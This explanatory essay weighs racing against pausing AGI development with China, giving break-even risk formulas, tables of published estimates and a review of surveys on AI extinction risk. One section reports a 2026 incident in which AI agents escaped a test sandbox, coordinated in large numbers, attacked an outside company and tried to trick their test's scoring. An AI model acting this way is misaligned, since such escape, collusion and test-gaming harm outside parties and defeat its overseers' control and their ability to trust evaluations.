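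It is less clear how China would treat distant countries. Panickssery notes that China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has over 700 bases. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its military, and the United States spends 3.4%. A commenter on the essay replied that the Mongols also never attacked a country that did not border theirs, and nobody would call them peaceful. A state's restraint when it is weaker than its rival is also poor evidence of what it would do without a rival. Better evidence would be how China treats countries that it does not claim but that already depend on it, and whether its demands on them grow as they become more dependent.

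The other uncertainty is whether oppression would ease once nobody could threaten the regime. OscarD tentatively thinks it might, since tiny drones could stop anyone who tried violence and leave the government free to ignore mere talk. The main evidence against this, he notes, is that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when they were secure. Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* argues that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. The rest served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state, an aim that a ruler would keep pursuing once he was safe.

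China today is not Mao's China, however. After his death, the Communist Party gave people far more economic freedom without giving up power. AI might also let a government shape beliefs without killing anyone, which would be better for most people than violent repression but perhaps worse for moral progress. In the table, if permanent rule has a 50% chance and easing raises its value from 0 to 0.5, the break-even risk falls from 58% to 36%.

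## Which inputs change the answer

Published break-even risks range from 0% to 90%, and much of the spread comes from authors comparing racing with different alternatives. The last column of the table restates each result as a break-even risk. The formulas from Abraham and colleagues and from Tan leave the payoffs open, so their entries use example payoffs that are not theirs.

| Estimate | Racing compared with | Risk assumed | Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | Published result | Break-even risk |
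|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| niplav, 2024 | Ceding to China | 10% | 0.84 to 0.89 | Racing slightly better | 16% |
| Katzke and Futerman, 2024 | International cooperation | No figure | No figure | Cooperation better | No figure |
| Abraham and colleagues, 2026 | Both sides building carefully | No figure | 0.76 in the example | A formula | 6% of added risk |
| Aarne and Petrie, 2025 | A verified agreement | 10% | 0 | Agreement holds if the first to cheat has under a 74% chance of winning | 0% to 33% |
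| Tan, 2025 | Letting the rival deploy first | No fixed figure | About 0.9 in the example | A bigger catastrophe deters nobody | 90% |
| Ash, 2026 | A pause that the rival secretly breaks | No figure | No figure | "Well north of 50%" | Over 50% |
| Papenhausen, 2026 | A mutual pause | Left open | 0.8 | A formula | 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good |
| Roussel and colleagues, 2026 | A mutual pause, or pausing alone | 15% | Varies with the cost of a catastrophe | A catastrophe must be 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as winning is good | 19% or 47% at v = 0.5 |

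The thresholds are 33% or lower when the alternative is an agreement that both sides keep. They are mostly higher when the rival builds regardless. niplav's 16% is the exception, because niplav thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as good as an American one and that a race would make China's system more dangerous. In the example for Tan's model, a safe defeat is worth about as much as in niplav's, but the threshold is 90% because Tan gives both sides the same risk.

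### Changing one input at a time

Someone in the middle of the debate might be sure that the rival will build (b = 1), value the rival's safe victory half as much as their own side's (v = 0.5), and put the rival's risk of losing control at 20%. Their break-even risk is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Change | Break-even risk |
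|---|---|---|
| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | from 0 to 1 | from 100% to 20% |
| Rival's risk of losing control (r) | from 5% to 50% | from 53% to 75% |
| Chance that the rival builds anyway (b), with n = 0.9 | from 100% to 50% | from 60% to 35% |
| The same | from 50% to 0% | from 35% to 10% |
| Value of a world where neither builds (n), with b = 50% | from 0.7 to 0.95 | from 45% to 33% |

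Lowering v, the value of the rival's victory, by 0.1 raises the threshold by eight points, while a ten-point change in r or b moves it by five. v also has the widest plausible range. Some serious people put it at 0 and others at nearly 0.9, while few would claim that China is 80% likely to lose control of its system and America is not.

The effect of v also depends on how likely the rival is to stop. If the rival has an even chance of stopping, moving v from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold only from 55% to 15%, half the original change, and if the rival is sure to stop, v has no effect. So two people who disagree about the Chinese government can still agree about a pause if they both think China would keep it. *Against Racing to AGI* relies on the rival's chance of stopping, since it argues that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

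### The chance of winning

All of these figures assume that a state that races will win. Suppose instead that it wins with probability w and that otherwise the rival does. If the rival's risk is r either way, racing is worth

w·(1 − p) + (1 − w)·v·(1 − r),

and ceding to a rival who is sure to build is worth v·(1 − r). The difference is

w·[(1 − p) − v·(1 − r)].

A lower chance of winning, w, shrinks the advantage of racing over ceding but cannot change its sign, so the break-even risk does not depend on w. In the central case, with a 30% risk for the racing state, racing beats ceding by 0.30 for a state that is sure to win and by 0.03 for one with a 10% chance. For both states, racing is the better choice at any risk below 60%.

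That stops being true if the race also makes the rival more dangerous. Let r′ be the rival's risk after a race, which is higher than r. The break-even risk is then

p* = 1 − v·(1 − r) − v·(r′ − r)·(1 − w)/w.

If a race raises the rival's risk from 20% to 30%, the threshold is still 60% for a state that is sure to win. It falls to 55% for a state with a 50% chance of winning, 40% for one with a 20% chance, and 15% for one with a 10% chance. The threshold falls because a state that is likely to lose mostly just makes its rival more reckless by racing.

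The chance of winning also matters if the rival might stop. LawAI, a group that works on law and AI, compares the AI race to a footrace between two runners at the same starting line. If the runners can agree to cancel it, neither wins a prize or suffers a punishment, and LawAI considers canceling the obvious choice. The calculation supports this when the two sides are about evenly matched. If there is a 50% chance that the rival stops when the state does, and n = 0.9, the threshold is 35% for a state that is sure to win but only 10% for a state with a 50% chance of winning. A state with less than about a 42% chance of winning should step back even if its own system would be perfectly safe.

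### The gap between the two risks

Whether a higher estimate of AI risk changes the answer depends on whose risk goes up. If the risk is 30% for the racing state and 20% for an unopposed rival, racing is worth 0.70 and ceding 0.40. If both risks rise by 30 points, to 60% and 50%, racing is worth 0.40 and ceding 0.25, so racing is still better. If only the racing state's risk rises, to 65%, racing is worth 0.35 and ceding is still worth 0.40, so ceding is better.

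Racing pays as long as the gap between the risks, p − r, is smaller than

(1 − v)·(1 − r).

The gap can be as large as 40 points in the central case, but only eight points for someone with v = 0.9. So someone who could live with a Chinese victory needs a fairly exact estimate of the gap, unlike someone who dreads one.

The size of the gap depends on whether alignment responds to time and effort. If the problem is easy, or hopeless whatever anyone does, a hurried state runs the same risk as a patient one. If patient work steadily reduces the risk, a state that hurries runs a much higher risk. niplav leaned towards the first view and wrote that success was "not very elastic to human effort".

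To see how elastic it would have to be, suppose that an unhurried rival has a 20% risk and that an equally competent racing state has two fewer years for safety research. If each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the racing state's risk is 20% divided by (1 − share)². The last column gives the share at which racing and ceding are equally good.

| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | Break-even risk | Share of the remaining risk that a year of research must remove |
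|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 51% |

Nobody has measured this share. The closest evidence is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, if things go on as usual, 18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, so the experts expect effort to reduce most of the dangers. But one of those five was dangerous capabilities, which is probably the closest of them to loss of control, and a catastrophe as defined here can be far smaller than a permanent loss of human power. The study is therefore better evidence that AI risks in general are elastic than that the alignment problem is.

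### When averages are enough

Seven averages were enough to reproduce niplav's simulation because the expected value of a formula that only adds its inputs, or multiplies independent ones, depends only on their averages. Uncertainty about a risk therefore doesn't change the answer if the average stays the same. It also doesn't matter that outcomes come in degrees, because any mixture of good, middling and bad results has the same expected value as some gamble between the best result and the worst, as Aarne and Petrie point out about their own all-or-nothing outcomes.

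The formula also stays accurate if p and r are correlated, because it never multiplies one by the other. It does multiply v by 1 − r, and v and r may well be correlated. Suppose there are even odds that AI will improve explosively. If it does, the winner dominates everyone and its system is hard to control, so v is 0.2 and r is 35%. If it doesn't, defeat is bearable and control is easier, so v is 0.8 and r is 5%. The averages, v = 0.5 and r = 20%, give the familiar threshold of 60%. Calculating each case separately and then averaging raises the value of ceding from 0.40 to 0.445 and lowers the threshold to 55.5%. The error is only a few points here, but in niplav's simulation, treating the two countries' arrival dates as independent put the American chance of winning at 53% instead of 84%.

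The average risk is also a poor guide for a state that can learn more before committing. Suppose its own risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, while the rival's is 20%. The average is 50%, which is below the threshold, so the state should race if it has to decide today, and racing is worth 0.50. If it can first find out its own risk, it will race at 10% and cede at 90%, which is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

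This gain disappears if the rival's risk always equals the state's own. If both risks are 90%, racing is worth 0.10 and ceding 0.05, so the state would race whatever it learned. The discovery would still be very valuable to a state that could arrange a mutual pause, which is worth far more than 0.10 when n = 0.9.

### Where the risk figures come from

Most quoted values of p come from the surveys that Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run since 2016. According to Portfolio, the median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of power in the latest round was 10%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. By those answers, about half of the researchers should want a mutual pause at n = 0.9, but most should still prefer racing to ceding in the central case, where the threshold is 60%.

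The sample has weaknesses that could push the figure in either direction. The researchers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The respondents also answered before the incidents of 2026. Their answers depended heavily on wording. They gave a median date of 2042 for even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Given that sensitivity, a difference of a few points of risk between surveys means little.

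*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the same framing effects, and of samples that overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Other samples lean the opposite way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to an event on existential risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% beforehand to a slightly reworded version of the question, compared with 5% among the researchers of 2023. Because the audience chose to come, the 50% is mainly evidence about who attends such events.

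Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the probability of such an outcome before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it. The 2050 deadline also makes these estimates harder to use for p, which is the risk if somebody builds a superhuman system. Someone who gives 10% by 2050, but thinks there is only an even chance that anyone builds such a system by then, is putting that risk at 20%.

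Public estimates from people inside the companies are often higher than the survey median. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he himself calls absurdly high. The interviewees know the systems better than most survey respondents do. But Palisade found them through its own contacts, and it admits that the sample is unrepresentative, with too many people from safety teams. Geoffrey Hinton, who has left the industry, gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV.

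Language models now give this answer too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including the surveys and the arguments about them, so their agreement probably repeats that writing and adds almost nothing to the evidence. Ten per cent may also be popular because it is a round number that people use for "unlikely but serious". A threshold of 10% for a mutual pause therefore falls where the estimates are least informative.

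Sceptics rarely give a number. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that present systems only improve parts of themselves, within goals and frameworks that people supply. He compares this to the chemistry of life, where scientists can make many of a cell's components but cannot assemble a cell that sustains itself. Researchers disagree about this. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 26% thought that AI capable of improving itself already existed and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years.

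If Klainerman is right, p is low for the foreseeable future, which favours racing. But without runaway improvement, the winner's lead is also less likely to be decisive, so losing does less harm and v rises. With v = 0.9 and a 2% risk for the rival, the break-even risk is about 12%. If one's own risk is also 2%, racing would still be better than ceding, but only by 0.98 to 0.88, which is a weak case for a crash programme.

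### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a hacking test and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to trick it.

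The July attack is better evidence than any survey that AI systems can act together against their makers' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: ability, propensity and access. The attack demonstrated propensity, and access to a target that the agents should never have reached. It did not demonstrate that people were unable to stop them. Investigators could count the messages afterwards, and the agents were pursuing a good test score, a much smaller aim than power. The incident also involved one American company, so it doesn't show how a Chinese system would behave, with or without a race.

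System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests, rate what the model is able to do. A high rating for hacking means that the model could do serious damage if it tried, or if somebody directed it to. The rating doesn't measure how likely the model is to try. A company may also add safeguards in response to a high rating, so the rating can go up while p goes down.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone puts the risk at 8% for both sides and thinks an incident like the one in July is twice as likely if AI will escape control as if it won't. The incident should then raise their estimate to about 15%. In the central case, this doesn't change the choice between racing and ceding, because racing is still worth twice as much as ceding. But 15% is above the 10% threshold for a mutual pause, so they would now keep a pause that the rival was keeping, whereas before the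 incident they would have broken it.

### Choices between racing and stopping

Governments usually decide whether to add a safety rule that slows AI development somewhat, rather than whether to race all-out or give up. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the size of that slowdown. The American bills then under discussion mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million for a company whose next model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

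He estimates that 2% would reduce America's tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. He considers a tenfold advantage equal to a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

Suppose China is a year behind, give or take a year, so America wins 84% of the time, and a racing America has a 30% risk of misalignment. Losing six days to the rules lowers America's chance of winning by about 0.4 percentage points. In the central case, the rules break even if they lower the American risk by 0.15 points, from 30% to 29.85%.

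Alexander wants strict safety rules, and his cost estimates are guesses. He considers the case where they are off by a factor of ten and ten such rules follow. Ten rules that each add 10% to costs would cut the advantage from tenfold to about fourfold and set the US back five to ten months. By the same calculation, they would have to lower the American risk from 30% to between 16% and 25% to break even. That is a large reduction to expect from regulation, so the objection that safety rules lose the race is reasonable against heavy rules, but not against the ones he describes.

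He also doubts that the rules would slow America on balance. Rules that keep a model from escaping also protect it from Chinese spies, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. He cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China directly would reduce the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. A government that wanted to protect its lead would therefore have much more reason to restrict chip sales than to cut safety tests.

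### The objection that the numbers are invented

The Nordic researchers who declined to give a probability have a strong case. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to calculate p, and v is a judgement about a world nobody has seen. A result such as 0.754 against 0.722 looks like a measurement, but it rests on round numbers that one person found plausible. niplav expected this complaint and answered it by asking readers to "criticize and calculate".

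The better reply is that people who refuse to use numbers still rely on them implicitly. Someone who would race at any risk, against a rival sure to build, has to believe that the rival's victory is at least as bad as losing control. Someone who would stop at a 10% risk even if China carried on, and who puts China's risk at 20%, needs v to be above 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which means preferring a Chinese victory to an American one. Few people who take this position believe that, so they are probably assuming that China would stop too, or that it would be much more careful than America. Either assumption may be right, but it is easier to see in the formula than in a slogan.

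The inputs can also be ranges, which avoids false precision. Suppose someone puts p between 5% and 40%, v between 0.3 and 0.7, and r between 10% and 30%. The threshold for ceding then lies between 37% and 79%, so racing beats ceding for nearly every combination, even though none of the inputs is known well. If n is between 0.8 and 0.95, the threshold for a mutual pause lies between 5% and 20%. The person's p could be above or below that threshold, so they cannot say whether they would keep a pause.

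Stating a risk as a number can still do harm that describing it in words would not. The title of niplav's post is based on a 10% risk estimate that niplav did not believe.
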